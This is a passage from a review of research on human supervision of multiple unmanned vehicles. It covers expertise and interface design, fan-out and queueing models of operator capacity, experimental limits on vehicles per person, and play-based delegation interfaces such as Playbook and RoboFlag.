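Fluent operators give commands quickly and accurately, with little deliberate searching for information. One explanation, which Kirlik attributed to the psychologist John Anderson and to Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, is that practice speeds up the reasoning steps a beginner uses. A beginner works through each step and keeps the intermediate results in short-term memory. With practice the steps run together, much as a computer program runs faster once it has been compiled. All the steps still happen, but the person no longer holds each result in memory and so cannot report it, which would explain why experts are bad at describing what they do.

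Kirlik thought it left something out. Experts who struggle to state their knowledge can use it immediately when shown a concrete problem. He suggested trying to write instructions for tying shoelaces. Many people can write them only by tying a pair and watching their hands. He had the same difficulty when he tried to write down a strategy for the helicopters.

He proposed that practice changes the kind of processing an operator does. Beginners have to work out what to do, but with practice they come to see it, as someone learning a second language stops translating sentences and just reads them. In his view, experts can't explain their choices because people in general can't explain how they recognise things. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, proposed a similar view called recognition-primed decision making, in which people recognise a situation as typical, recognise a typical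 response to it, and check that response by imagining how it would go.

Kirlik also pointed to research showing that people handle the same problem very differently when its presentation changes. In a 1985 study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon made one version sixteen times as hard as another without altering the underlying problem. Kirlik, Markert and Shively (1990), in *Perceptual and contextual influences on dynamic decision-making performance*, also emphasised that the concrete context of a task strongly affects how people carry it out. This research is a good reason to take displays seriously, but it is weaker support for Kirlik's account of expertise, because a new presentation can make a puzzle easier for a beginner to reason about without the beginner having learned to see the answer.

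The helicopter data cannot settle the dispute about what changes with practice, because Kirlik analysed only final sessions and left learning out of the model. A record of how one person's choices, delays and requests for information changed over many hours would be more relevant.

Even for final sessions, behaviour does not show which part of the model accounts for an operator's choices. Suppose an operator never sends a helicopter beyond its fuel range. The perceptual part might give distant points a score of zero, or the selection part might receive high scores for them and reject them. The operator would type the same commands either way. Kirlik acknowledged this, and claimed only that a model relying mostly on perception was consistent with what the crews did.

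The label "perceptual" also overstates the role of perception. The cargo score combines a distance that the operator can see on the map with fuel and missile counts that appear only on request. The expert seldom requested these counts, so he must have remembered or estimated them, or done without. Kirlik acknowledged as a weakness that the work did not clearly separate perception from memory. The scoring can equally be read as an example of utility theory, in which people weigh the costs and benefits of each option. Kirlik thought the two accounts were compatible, with perception supplying the values to be weighed.

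An experiment could better separate the accounts by showing practised operators the same information in an unfamiliar form. They should become much slower if they had mainly learned to see opportunities in the old display, and less so if they had learned to reason faster. The result would not be decisive, because fast reasoning steps may also depend on how the information is presented.

### Displays that show what is possible

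A display that shows what each vehicle can do helps operators whether they see what to do or quickly work it out. Kirlik and colleagues suggested in their 1993 paper that when an operator has to do extra reasoning, the design may be at fault for providing too little perceptual information.

The helicopter simulation had several faults of this sort. To work out fuel range, for example, the operator had to press a button twice to call up a figure and then judge a distance by eye. A display could draw an ellipse showing how far each helicopter can go and still get home. Low-flying helicopters slowed by trees were also hard to spot, because the operator had to look at the map several times to notice that they were barely moving. A different symbol for low altitude would make these helicopters obvious.

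Such a display can show only information the system has. It could show how much more weight a helicopter can lift, but not whether a particular piece of cargo is light enough, because nobody knows that until a helicopter loads it. If the display marked the cargo as safe to collect, it would present a guess as a fact.

Kim Vicente and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design, a general method for designing displays along these lines. It builds on Rasmussen's division of human performance into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like steering the scout with a joystick. Rule-based behaviour responds to a familiar cue with a familiar action, such as sending a helicopter home when the low-fuel warning appears. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning about a new problem from an understanding of how the system works, such as finding out why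 one helicopter is using fuel twice as fast as another on the same route.

Ecological interface design aims to avoid forcing people to work at a higher level than the task requires, and it has one principle for each level. At the skill level, people should be able to act directly on the display. An operator might drag a line from a helicopter to its destination instead of typing G and setting a cursor. At the rule level, each constraint in the system should have its own cue on the display, and that cue should always mean the same thing. At the knowledge level, the display should show how the whole system works, from its purpose down to its parts, so the operator can reason from the display instead of from memory.

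### Tests with learners

*Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* (Kirlik, 1993), a report to NASA, includes an experiment by Kirlik's student Merrick Kossack on ecological task analysis, a method related to ecological interface design. The designer identifies the actions the task makes possible and which of them the display makes hard to recognise or carry out, then changes the display accordingly. The method concentrates on choosing actions in normal operation, while ecological interface design deals more with rare events.

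Kossack used a computer game called Star Cruiser. The player flies a spacecraft between solar systems, puts it into orbit, sends out probes and collection tools, retrieves them and docks at a base. Kossack analysed how experienced players did this and changed the display to help with eleven parts of the game, including choosing a destination and telling which mode the spacecraft was in. One group of players used the original display and another used the enhanced one. They played normally in sessions 3 to 14. In the next two sessions they also had to solve maths problems, presumably to raise their workload.

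The enhanced display improved performance in the early sessions. Its effect also depended on whether a change helped players choose an action or carry one out. These results support the idea that a better display makes a task easier to learn, but they do not show whether perception was the reason. Many features changed at once, and a change that makes it easier to put the spacecraft into orbit may save effort without making choices clearer. Kossack was careful not to generalise from one game to larger systems.

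Kirlik, Walker and colleagues (1996), in *Supporting Perception in the Service of Dynamic Decision-Making*, treated support for perception as a form of training. They argued that skilled people cope with time pressure by using shortcuts based on perception and pattern recognition, and that training should build these shortcuts instead of teaching abstract strategies that take a lot of thought. In two studies, they found that people became skilled faster when the training supported perception.

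Faster learning is useful if the display will always be there, but less so if people later have to work without it, because they may have learned to follow the aid instead of learning the task. Removing the aid would test this. Kossack had his players switch to the other display in sessions 17 and 18, but the benefit he claimed in his conclusion was for early sessions with the enhanced display. Neither that conclusion nor the 1996 finding of faster learning is evidence that the advantage lasts without the aid.

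### When something unexpected happens

A display that highlights good actions depends on its designer having anticipated when those actions are good. Suppose a designer had turned the search scores in Kirlik's model into a coloured map for operators to follow. The colours would have been helpful for most of the session but wrong in the last few minutes, when the best remaining ground was in the forest. Kirlik worked this out himself, but a beginner who had learned to fly to the brightest patch might not have.

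Equipment faults could cause more trouble, because a fuel-range ellipse calculated from a false reading would look exactly like a correct one. Neither the model nor the expert ever faced a false fuel reading or a leaking tank. Kirlik accepted that people may deal with novel situations through explicit reasoning, which his model did not cover. An operator who has always been able to see the answer on the display may have had little practice at that reasoning.

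In ecological interface design, a display should show the constraints on the system and leave the choice of action to the operator. Vicente objected that ordinary task analysis describes a single sequence of actions, while real systems start in different states, suffer unpredictable disturbances and have users who work in different ways. Constraints apply in many more situations than any one procedure does. For example, if a display shows the fuel a helicopter should have used for its speed and weight next to the fuel that has actually left the tank, a leak appears as a gap between the two, even if the designer never thought about leaks.

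For the search map, the same reasoning favours showing unsearched ground, flying speed and fuel range in separate layers rather than as a single score. An operator can then decide near the end of a session that slow flying no longer matters. But separate layers take longer to read than one bright patch, so the aid saves the operator less time.

This reply is convincing only as far as the designer has identified the right constraints and the sensors can measure them. The fuel comparison would reveal a leak but not a faulty gauge that happened to give the expected reading. Kossack found an advantage for the enhanced display when people were learning to play a game in normal operation. This supports the claim that good displays speed up learning, but does not test whether they help when something unforeseen goes wrong.

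## Measuring how many vehicles one person can handle

In the 1980s experiment, one practised operator handled four helicopters and a scout well, while most of the other single operators barely broke even with the same vehicles. A designer can't work out from that result whether the next system should have three vehicles or ten. In the 2000s, engineers and computer scientists tried to calculate how many vehicles one person could handle by measuring how long a vehicle can operate alone and how long the operator then needs to put it right.

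### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it to restore that level. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich combined the two into a formula for fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle effectively:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

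Suppose the neglect time is 120 seconds and the interaction time is 20. After spending 20 seconds on the first vehicle, the operator can ignore it for 120, which is enough time to visit six others for 20 seconds each. The operator can therefore handle seven vehicles in a round of 140 seconds, returning to the first just as it needs help again. With an eighth vehicle, a round would last 160 seconds, and each vehicle would spend 20 seconds of it below standard.

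The formula assumes that all the vehicles are alike and do separate jobs. For mixed teams, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the same reasoning to check whether a particular team is feasible. Each vehicle's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with the others. If three vehicles each need 20 seconds of the operator's attention and one of them can manage alone for only 30 seconds, the team fails because the other two take 40.

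The formula also shows that queuing commands helps when each visit to a vehicle takes time beyond typing. Suppose, as before, that each command takes five seconds to type and a minute to carry out, and that the operator also spends 15 seconds per visit finding the vehicle and working out what it has been doing. Giving one command per visit then allows 60/20 + 1, or four vehicles, while giving four allows 240/35 + 1, or nearly eight. Without those 15 seconds, the ratio of neglect time to interaction time would be 12 in both cases (60/5 and 240/20), so a longer list would gain nothing.

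Those extra seconds are probably a large part of real interaction time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: monitoring the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part when people directed several robots.

### How researchers measure the two times

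Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the vehicle. Olsen and Wood first measured it from the vehicle alone, by putting a simulated robot at a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the periods for which people actually left the robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early. They also set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones.

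Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their own formula has no "+ 1":

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

The two formulas give the same result if the vehicle keeps working while the operator interacts with it, because activity time then includes interaction time. If the vehicle stands still during the interaction, activity time equals neglect time, and the example gives 120/20, or six. The operator still looks after seven vehicles, but one is always standing still while the operator attends to it.

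To measure fan-out directly, Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they were likely to need and counted how many were active on average. By this count, the best pair in the 1980s experiment had a fan-out of about three, because their four commanded helicopters were idle for 25 percent of the session. But they had no spare helicopters, so the figure does not show how many more their navigator could have used.

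Interaction time was the hardest to measure because so much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood instead divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. In one test, eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze with 18 robots. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a path around the obstacles they could sense. Average fan-out was 1.5 for the simplest, 2.9 for those that bounced and 5.1 for those that planned, while interaction effort stayed close to 3 for all three types. Because every robot had the same interface, Olsen and Wood took the similar interaction effort as support for their formula.

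The test is weaker evidence for a fixed interaction time than it appears. If each command starts a new spell of activity, average activity time divided by the average number of active robots equals the length of the session divided by the number of commands. The test therefore shows that people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had, which is consistent with a fixed interaction time but does not measure it.

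The fan-out figures are still useful because they show how much fan-out depends on the conditions. When the experimenters reduced the density of obstacles from 35 to 22 percent, fan-out for the most capable robots rose from 5.1 to 9.1. When they tripled the speed of the simplest robots, which then reached obstacles sooner, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9. Fan-out also depended on motivation. Paid volunteers working alone often made little effort, and fan-out was much higher once groups raced for prizes.

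To measure neglect time, Crandall and Goodrich's team had forty students drive simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the program locked it for a random period of up to a minute while the student did arithmetic or drove a second robot. The researchers then plotted each robot's progress towards its goal against the time since the student last attended to it. A designer can choose a minimum standard and read off the neglect time where the curve drops below it.

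After 30 seconds without attention, robots following a list of waypoints were still working at about 40 percent of capacity. The performance of robots that students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had fallen to zero or close to it. This is direct evidence that queued commands lengthen neglect time, at least for navigation.

The advantage was less clear when eight people drove a real robot around a condemned building. The robot's position estimate was inaccurate, so it did not always reach the operator's waypoints. With junction-by-junction commands, the robot performed better while the operator was attending to it, but its performance declined faster once the operator stopped.

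A lower minimum standard lengthens neglect time, so a claim that one person can handle ten vehicles may partly reflect a tolerance for poor performance.

### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

The basic formula describes an ideal operator. According to *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007), it assumes that vehicles need help one at a time and get it immediately. It also assumes that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and always attends to the vehicle that needs it.

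To allow for real operators, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time, which has three sources:

- **Interaction:** the vehicle waits while the operator works out what is wrong with it and enters a solution.
- **Queueing:** the vehicle waits while the operator deals with another one.
- **Loss of situation awareness:** the vehicle waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

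Interaction time already includes the wait during an interaction. The other two add up to the wait time in the revised formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With the same 120 seconds of neglect time and 20 of interaction time, short waits lower the result quickly:

| Wait time | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 120/20 + 1 | 7 |
| 10 seconds | 120/30 + 1 | 5 |
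| 20 seconds | 120/40 + 1 | 4 |
| 40 seconds | 120/60 + 1 | 3 |

This formula treats every second that a vehicle waits as a second of the operator's time, so, unlike the first formula, it does not follow from fitting visits into a gap. Counting the wait this way is reasonable if the operator was idle and failed to notice a problem. But when a vehicle waits in a queue, the operator is busy with another vehicle, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time, so adding the wait counts it twice. The revised figure is likely to be too low when most of the waiting comes from queues. Cummings and Mitchell offered it as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone could control.

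In one experiment, twelve people, most with military and piloting experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes without help, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did one session with seven plan changes and another with thirteen.

The experimenters compared four versions of the display, with three people using each. One showed the schedule as a text table, and another as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of upcoming busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The most automated version used management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

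Loss of situation awareness caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queueing. Some operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the display. The 36 percent fall came with management by exception, where the computer had taken over arming and firing but operators still missed some other problems.

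The display that warned of busy periods did badly in the busier session. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed help at the time.

Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. The number of aircraft was always four, so the percentages, including the two-thirds drop, describe changes in the capacity the formula predicts rather than changes anyone observed. The experimenters also measured lost awareness indirectly, by recording it whenever a vehicle had a problem and the operator was doing nothing. An operator who had stopped to think about the problem could therefore have been counted as unaware of it.

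### How busy an operator can be

Utilization, the share of a session that the operator spends actively dealing with tasks, is a simpler measure. In the example, each vehicle takes up 20 seconds of every 140, or about 14 percent of the operator's time. Seven vehicles, the fan-out ceiling in the basic formula, therefore take up all of it and leave no time for looking around, answering a message or recovering from a mistake.

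Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when their utilization was above 70 percent. In one of these, an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, people redirected cruise missiles in flight. In the example, four vehicles would keep the operator busy 57 percent of the time and five would do so 71 percent of the time, so a designer who applied the 70 percent limit would stop at four. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a review of how many craft one pilot could control, traces the 70 percent figure to earlier work in systems engineering and queueing theory.

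Queueing theory helps to explain why an operator needs spare time. It treats the operator as a clerk at a single counter and the vehicles as customers. In the simplest textbook queue, where customers arrive at random and the time each one needs also varies at random,

average wait = average service time × utilization / (1 − utilization)

If each visit takes 20 seconds on average, a vehicle waits 20 seconds at 50 percent utilization, 47 seconds at 70 percent and 180 seconds at 90 percent. The waits grow even though the operator makes no mistakes in this model, because a busy operator has fewer gaps in which to catch up when several vehicles need help at once.

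This calculation exaggerates the waits for a small team, since seven vehicles can never form a queue of twenty. The curve has no sudden bend at 70 percent. It supports leaving some slack in general, but the right amount depends on how long the vehicles can safely wait.

Nehme and Cummings built a more realistic queueing model in which each vehicle has its own neglect and interaction times. The operator can intervene before a vehicle needs help, and can handle vehicles in order of arrival or priority. In the simulations, performance fell steeply as utilization rose. But Nehme and Cummings had built in the assumption that operators lose situation awareness when they are very busy or have very little to do, so the result is not independent evidence that busy operators perform worse.

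*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* provides better evidence, from an experiment with 74 people. High utilization went with longer waits caused by lapses of attention, and adding this measured relationship to the researchers' simulation made its predictions more accurate. This supports the link between being busy and overlooking vehicles, but a designer still needs to know how much waiting a mission can tolerate before limiting the number of vehicles per person.

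Utilization also counts someone watching the map as idle, even if they are thinking hard about what to do next. Two operators who are both busy 60 percent of the time may have very different workloads if one is confirming routine messages and the other is replanning an attack. High utilization can even result from poor performance, because mistakes create extra work.

Other queueing models include the machines as well as the operator. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy model in which the customers are tasks, and the operator, the software and the vehicles all serve them. In the scenario, one person defends an oil platform. An unknown contact waits for the operator to assign a surface vehicle, for the vehicle to reach it, and for the operator to decide from a picture whether it is an enemy. If it is, the task goes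 back into the queue for an underwater vehicle to attack the contact. A designer could use such a model to see whether the delay comes from the operator or from slow vehicles, since a better display would help only if it comes from the operator.

### Why two averages do not describe a team

Fan-out formulas are useful to a designer only if measurements from one team size can predict results for another. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether they can. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze in eight-minute sessions. Before a robot could pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for examining a camera image. Any robot still in the maze at the end of the session was lost.

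The number of objects people collected rose as the team grew to six robots, then levelled off. But they lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four. The best size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

Interaction time was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but neglect time was much longer with larger teams. People with few robots kept interrupting them to adjust their routes, while people with many let them run until they arrived. People with more robots also sent them deeper into the maze, so the journeys took longer. As a result, the basic formula predicted a higher fan-out the more robots people already had.

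Crandall and Cummings compared four ways of predicting the best team size:

| Method | Prediction, when the best size was four to six |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with team size; about four when measured with eight robots |
| Neglect time / interaction time + 1 | Rose with team size; between four and six only when measured with six or eight robots |
| The same formula with wait time | Fairly steady, but too low |
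| Curves of robot performance with and without attention | Three when measured with two, four or eight robots; five when measured with six |

None of the methods consistently gave the right answer. The formula with wait time was steadier because the longer neglect times in large teams came with longer waits, and the two changes partly cancelled out. Counting queueing time twice may be one reason its predictions were too low.

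They object that neglect time and interaction time describe how an operator works with one robot at a time, while a team's performance also depends on how well the operator divides attention among the robots. They proposed several measures of this, including how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, awareness of the team as a whole, and waits due to lost awareness. They also simulated the rest of the mission under different choices to estimate how often people chose the right robot. People did so less often as the team grew. An operator who chooses well may therefore do better than a faster one who keeps helping the wrong robot.

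Averages also hide variation. If every vehicle runs for exactly 120 seconds between visits, the operator can visit them in turn. If half the runs last 20 seconds and half last 220, the average is the same, but several vehicles will often need help at the same time.

Crandall and Cummings therefore built a simulation that used the full range of observed times and choices. It predicted the number of objects reasonably well for teams of the same size as those that supplied the data, but less accurately for teams of a very different size, especially when the data came from teams of two. One likely reason is that people treat robots differently when they have more of them, which had also been a problem for neglect time.

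Crandall, Cummings and Nehme developed this approach in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. Their model uses probabilities for how a vehicle's condition changes with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator takes to choose a vehicle, and which vehicle the operator chooses. These probabilities can change during a mission, for example when time is running out. The model can predict the effects of changing the interface or the vehicles' autonomy, but it needs detailed records of people using the system or a simulation of it. The original formula needs only two numbers, so it is still useful for a first estimate.

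### Published ceilings

According to the Defense Intelligence Agency review, one person can control up to 16 craft if the job is only to select destinations, up to seven if the piloting or mission is moderately complex, and up to four if the craft are complex and of different kinds. The review found no published research on one person piloting several spacecraft, so it relied on studies of air traffic controllers and unmanned vehicles.

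The evidence behind the three numbers is thin. For 16, the review compares Cummings and Guerlain's missile operators with a chess grandmaster playing many games at once, where the question is how many games the grandmaster could play before having to analyse each position afresh. It adds that the answer agrees with research on air traffic control. For seven, it cites work by Cummings in which waiting reduced the maximum. Four comes from simulations by Ruff and colleagues with imperfect automation, and the review notes that it matches the three to five items people can hold in working memory. Cummings thought four was too low as a general limit because the piloting in Ruff's task was much more demanding.

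*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) provides clearer evidence that the limit depends on the task. It reports a series of Israeli studies that tested experienced military operators in a realistic simulated control room.

The first study was about monitoring the health of the aircraft, including their engines and communications. Five operators started with a paper checklist and saw the readings for one aircraft at a time. They needed five minutes to check each aircraft, and found monitoring five aircraft exhausting within an hour. The researchers then put all the aircraft on the screen together and marked abnormal readings. Checking an aircraft then took two minutes, and operators detected most faults within about five seconds.

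The researchers changed the display further and added aircraft until each operator had 20. In one version, operators felt they were losing control after the seventeenth. In another, which showed one health icon per aircraft on the map, they could monitor 15 to 17 for faults. When the display also let them trace the cause of a fault, the same operators managed only up to ten, because diagnosis took time away from monitoring.

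In the second study, ten operators controlled the mission and the cameras. Two aircraft worked well when both followed the same vehicle and one automatically positioned itself relative to the other. Operators kept the camera locked on the target 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent with one aircraft. Three aircraft were too many when operators had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven of the ten gave up before the end.

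The researchers then provided tools that could, for example, move a camera automatically through a list of points. With these tools, one person could use three aircraft to watch a building, and missed 3 percent of the vehicles going in or out. A team of three without the tools missed 1 percent, but took longer to settle into the task and more often reported the same vehicle twice. With four aircraft, single operators felt lost, and some ignored at least one of the video feeds.

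| Task | Vehicles per person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting destinations | 16 | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Noticing faults in aircraft | About 15 | Porat and colleagues |
| Noticing faults and finding their causes | Up to 10 | Porat and colleagues |
| Moderately complex piloting or missions | 7 | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Fetching objects from a maze | 4 to 6 | Crandall and Cummings |
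| Complex craft of different kinds | 4 | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Watching a building through several cameras, with tools | 3 | Porat and colleagues |

Neglect time and interaction time account for much of this spread. An operator can read a health icon in a moment, and the aircraft can fly on safely until the icon changes. But a car can leave a building at any moment, so an operator watching for one can hardly neglect the camera unless software is set up to detect the car. Software that recognised cars could help that operator much more than a better autopilot, which would save little time because the operator spends it watching the camera.

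The exact numbers are less reliable than the order of the tasks. The Israeli studies involved five to ten operators at each of these stages, all experienced men, and the researchers changed the displays between tests. A limit from such a study describes trained people using a particular system for a short time, so it does not show how many aircraft they could safely handle through a night shift.

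It may not be worthwhile for operators to supervise as many vehicles as they can. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared people working alone with pairs who shared a team of simulated robots. The robots searched for bombs and, in some sessions, mines. Each member of a pair used over 35 percent fewer robots than a person working alone. In the sessions with mines, they also answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported less time pressure.

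On average, the pairs found less than twice as much as people working alone. When the robots searched only for bombs, a pair found about seven and a single person found five. In the sessions with mines, a pair found about 31 mines and a single person found 28, partly because the remaining mines became harder to find. The second person added little to the mine search but gave the team more capacity to deal with anything else that came up. Whether that is worth another salary depends on how often other things come up, which fan-out does not measure.

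## Commanding by named plans instead of single actions

An operator who gives every vehicle its own list of commands has to work out and enter each list separately. A sports captain can direct several people more quickly by calling the name of a play the team has practised. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) applied this idea to combat aircraft in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. (Christopher Miller is not the engineer who worked on the helicopter simulation.) With their software, Playbook, the operator calls a play by name and may specify any part of it, and the software fills in the rest.

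The US defence research agency DARPA, which paid for some of the work, wanted one person to control at least five aircraft. At the time, a single unmanned aircraft over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people.

### From one call to many actions

Playbook relies on a model of the possible tasks, which the operator and the software share. The model breaks each task into smaller ones and records which are compulsory, which are optional and which must come first. For example, the play "airfield denial", an attack on an enemy airfield, always includes flying in, attacking and flying out. It can also include an attack on the air defences. Flying in always starts with take-off, and the aircraft can then travel in formation or dispersed.

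To use the prototype, the operator picks airfield denial from a menu of three missions and marks four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. These five selections can be enough for a complete plan. The operator can also choose the aircraft, require a formation or limit the height at take-off. After each choice, the planning software removes options that are no longer feasible.

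When the operator presses Finish Plan, the software makes the remaining choices and shows the result. If it can't find a workable plan, perhaps because the target is too far away for the fuel available, it reports the problem. A separate program is meant to adjust the plan continually during the flight and pass instructions to each aircraft's controls.

Suppose the helicopters of the 1980s had a similar play, in which two of them attack red enemy 6 and come home. Without it, the operator would have to type three lines for each helicopter:

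| Part of the play | Helicopter F1 | Helicopter F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the staging point, then to the target, and attack | ER6:G,G,A | ER6:G,G,A |
| Fly to the rendezvous point | S:G | S:G |
| Fly home, refuel and rearm | X:U | X:U |

The operator would enter ten actions, place the crosshairs six times, and press Enable eight times, once for each line and once for each attack. With a play like the one in the prototype, they would make five selections, and the number would stay the same for four helicopters.

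The comparison slightly flatters the play, because the presses of Enable are a safeguard that a designer could add to a play as well.

### What the operator leaves open

A play reduces interaction time because one command covers several vehicles and the operator does not have to work out each vehicle's part. This could raise fan-out. Having less to work out probably matters more than having less to type, since Olsen and Wood found that entering commands was a minor part of directing several robots.

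Plays also help with long queues, where the operator has to choose commands well before the vehicles reach them. Miller and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets an aircraft's flaps to 3.17 degrees at a precise fraction of a second. Such a plan would be out of date long before take-off. A play leaves details like this until the aircraft needs them, when more information is available. But the software then chooses them, so the operator has to trust it to choose well.

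The operator decides how much to leave open. An operator with time, or with little trust in the software, can go down through the task model and specify the route or even the speed, while one in a hurry can give only the name of the play and the details it requires. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* that this flexibility can improve situation awareness, balance workload and make people more willing to accept automation. Miller and colleagues had expected such benefits in 2002, but had not yet built a simulation that could test for them.

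Quick commands are less precise. A pilot who tells an unmanned wingman to "reconnoiter" an area gives a complex order in a moment but also lets the wingman take any path at any speed. If the software's definition of "reconnoiter" differs from the pilot's, such a short command gives the pilot little chance to notice the difference.

Choosing how much to delegate also takes work. An operator with a fixed list of commands only has to decide what a vehicle should do, while an operator with a playbook also has to decide how much of that to specify. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, designed a similar system for ground robots, with mission templates that the operator or the software could fill in. They named extra workload and slow switching between tasks as possible drawbacks to investigate.

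### The RoboFlag experiments

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in RoboFlag, a computer game of capture the flag. Each person directed a team of up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. They could send robots from waypoint to waypoint or call plays, such as patrolling the border.

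In one experiment, people could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend, and the delegation interface helped them win more often and finish sooner. In another, people performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though their workload rose slightly. This result favours offering plays alongside manual control rather than instead of it. Someone who has only plays cannot correct a robot by hand when no play suits the situation.

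In *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, Furukawa describes another experiment, which compared eight interfaces with teams of four and eight robots. Some interfaces let people command only one robot at a time or only the whole team, while others let them select any number of robots. The commands were waypoints, plays or "superplays", which gave several robots a joint plan to attack, defend or do some of each.

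| Commands available | One robot at a time | Any number of robots | The whole team only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Plays | Tested | Tested | – |
| Superplays | – | Tested | Tested |
| All three | – | Tested | – |

The four interfaces in the middle column counted as flexible, and the one at the bottom was the most flexible. People performed better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

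Participants reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and with waypoints alone than with plays or superplays. The researchers suspected that with eight robots, the effort of choosing among so many options cancelled out the benefit of having those options.

Furukawa tested this explanation with a simulated operator, in 1,000 runs for each interface and team size. The simulated workload was high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, as the explanation predicts. But Furukawa had assumed that people take longer to decide when they have more options and have to intervene more often when they have more robots. For someone steering a freely chosen group by waypoints, for example, the assumed probability of having to intervene was 0.2 with four robots and 0.4 with eight.

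The simulation therefore shows that the explanation is consistent with the workload people reported, but it is not independent evidence for the explanation. After the first run gave too low a workload for the interfaces that commanded the whole team, Furukawa also raised some of the probabilities, which improved the fit. The advantage could have disappeared for another reason. For example, with eight robots on each side, people may have been too busy following the game to use any interface's strengths.

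### Plays that fit the job

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tried plays on a more realistic military task than capture the flag, a simple game with a few obvious strategies. Twelve young men worked in pairs of friends or colleagues, and each pair shared three or five simulated aircraft. All played video games for at least ten hours a week, but none had military or flying experience.

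One member of each pair watched a building entrance in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones and fire on any military vehicle that acquired a gun. Before firing, they had to confirm the target with a second aircraft's camera. They also answered chat messages about the mission.

The pairs did this by hand, with camera tools and with plays. One of the tools linked the cameras of two aircraft so that they pointed at the same place. One play sent aircraft to watch a point, another sent them to watch a route, and the third prepared an attack by locking the cameras of the chosen aircraft onto the target and putting a laser and a weapon on standby. The operator still had to switch on the laser and fire.

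| | By hand | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in attacking armed vehicles | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays halved the time to attack in the city, where tall buildings and traffic made it hard to find the target with a second aircraft. On the road, where targets were easier to see, attack times did not differ reliably among the three methods. Overall scores for plays and manual control did not differ reliably either, but speed did not count toward those scores.

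People rated their workload about the same with all three methods. They answered fewer messages with plays than with manual control, but answered them faster. Fern and colleagues suggest that both plays and tools may have narrowed people's attention, but note that participants had little practice with either.

They attribute the plays' success largely to how well each one matched a part of the job. They warn that a small set of plays would help less where tasks change often, unless operators could easily modify them. This is an important limit on the result, because the participants never faced a job that had no play written for it. In that situation an operator may call a play that nearly fits, or have to return to manual control after losing practice at it.

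### The cost of switching between tasks

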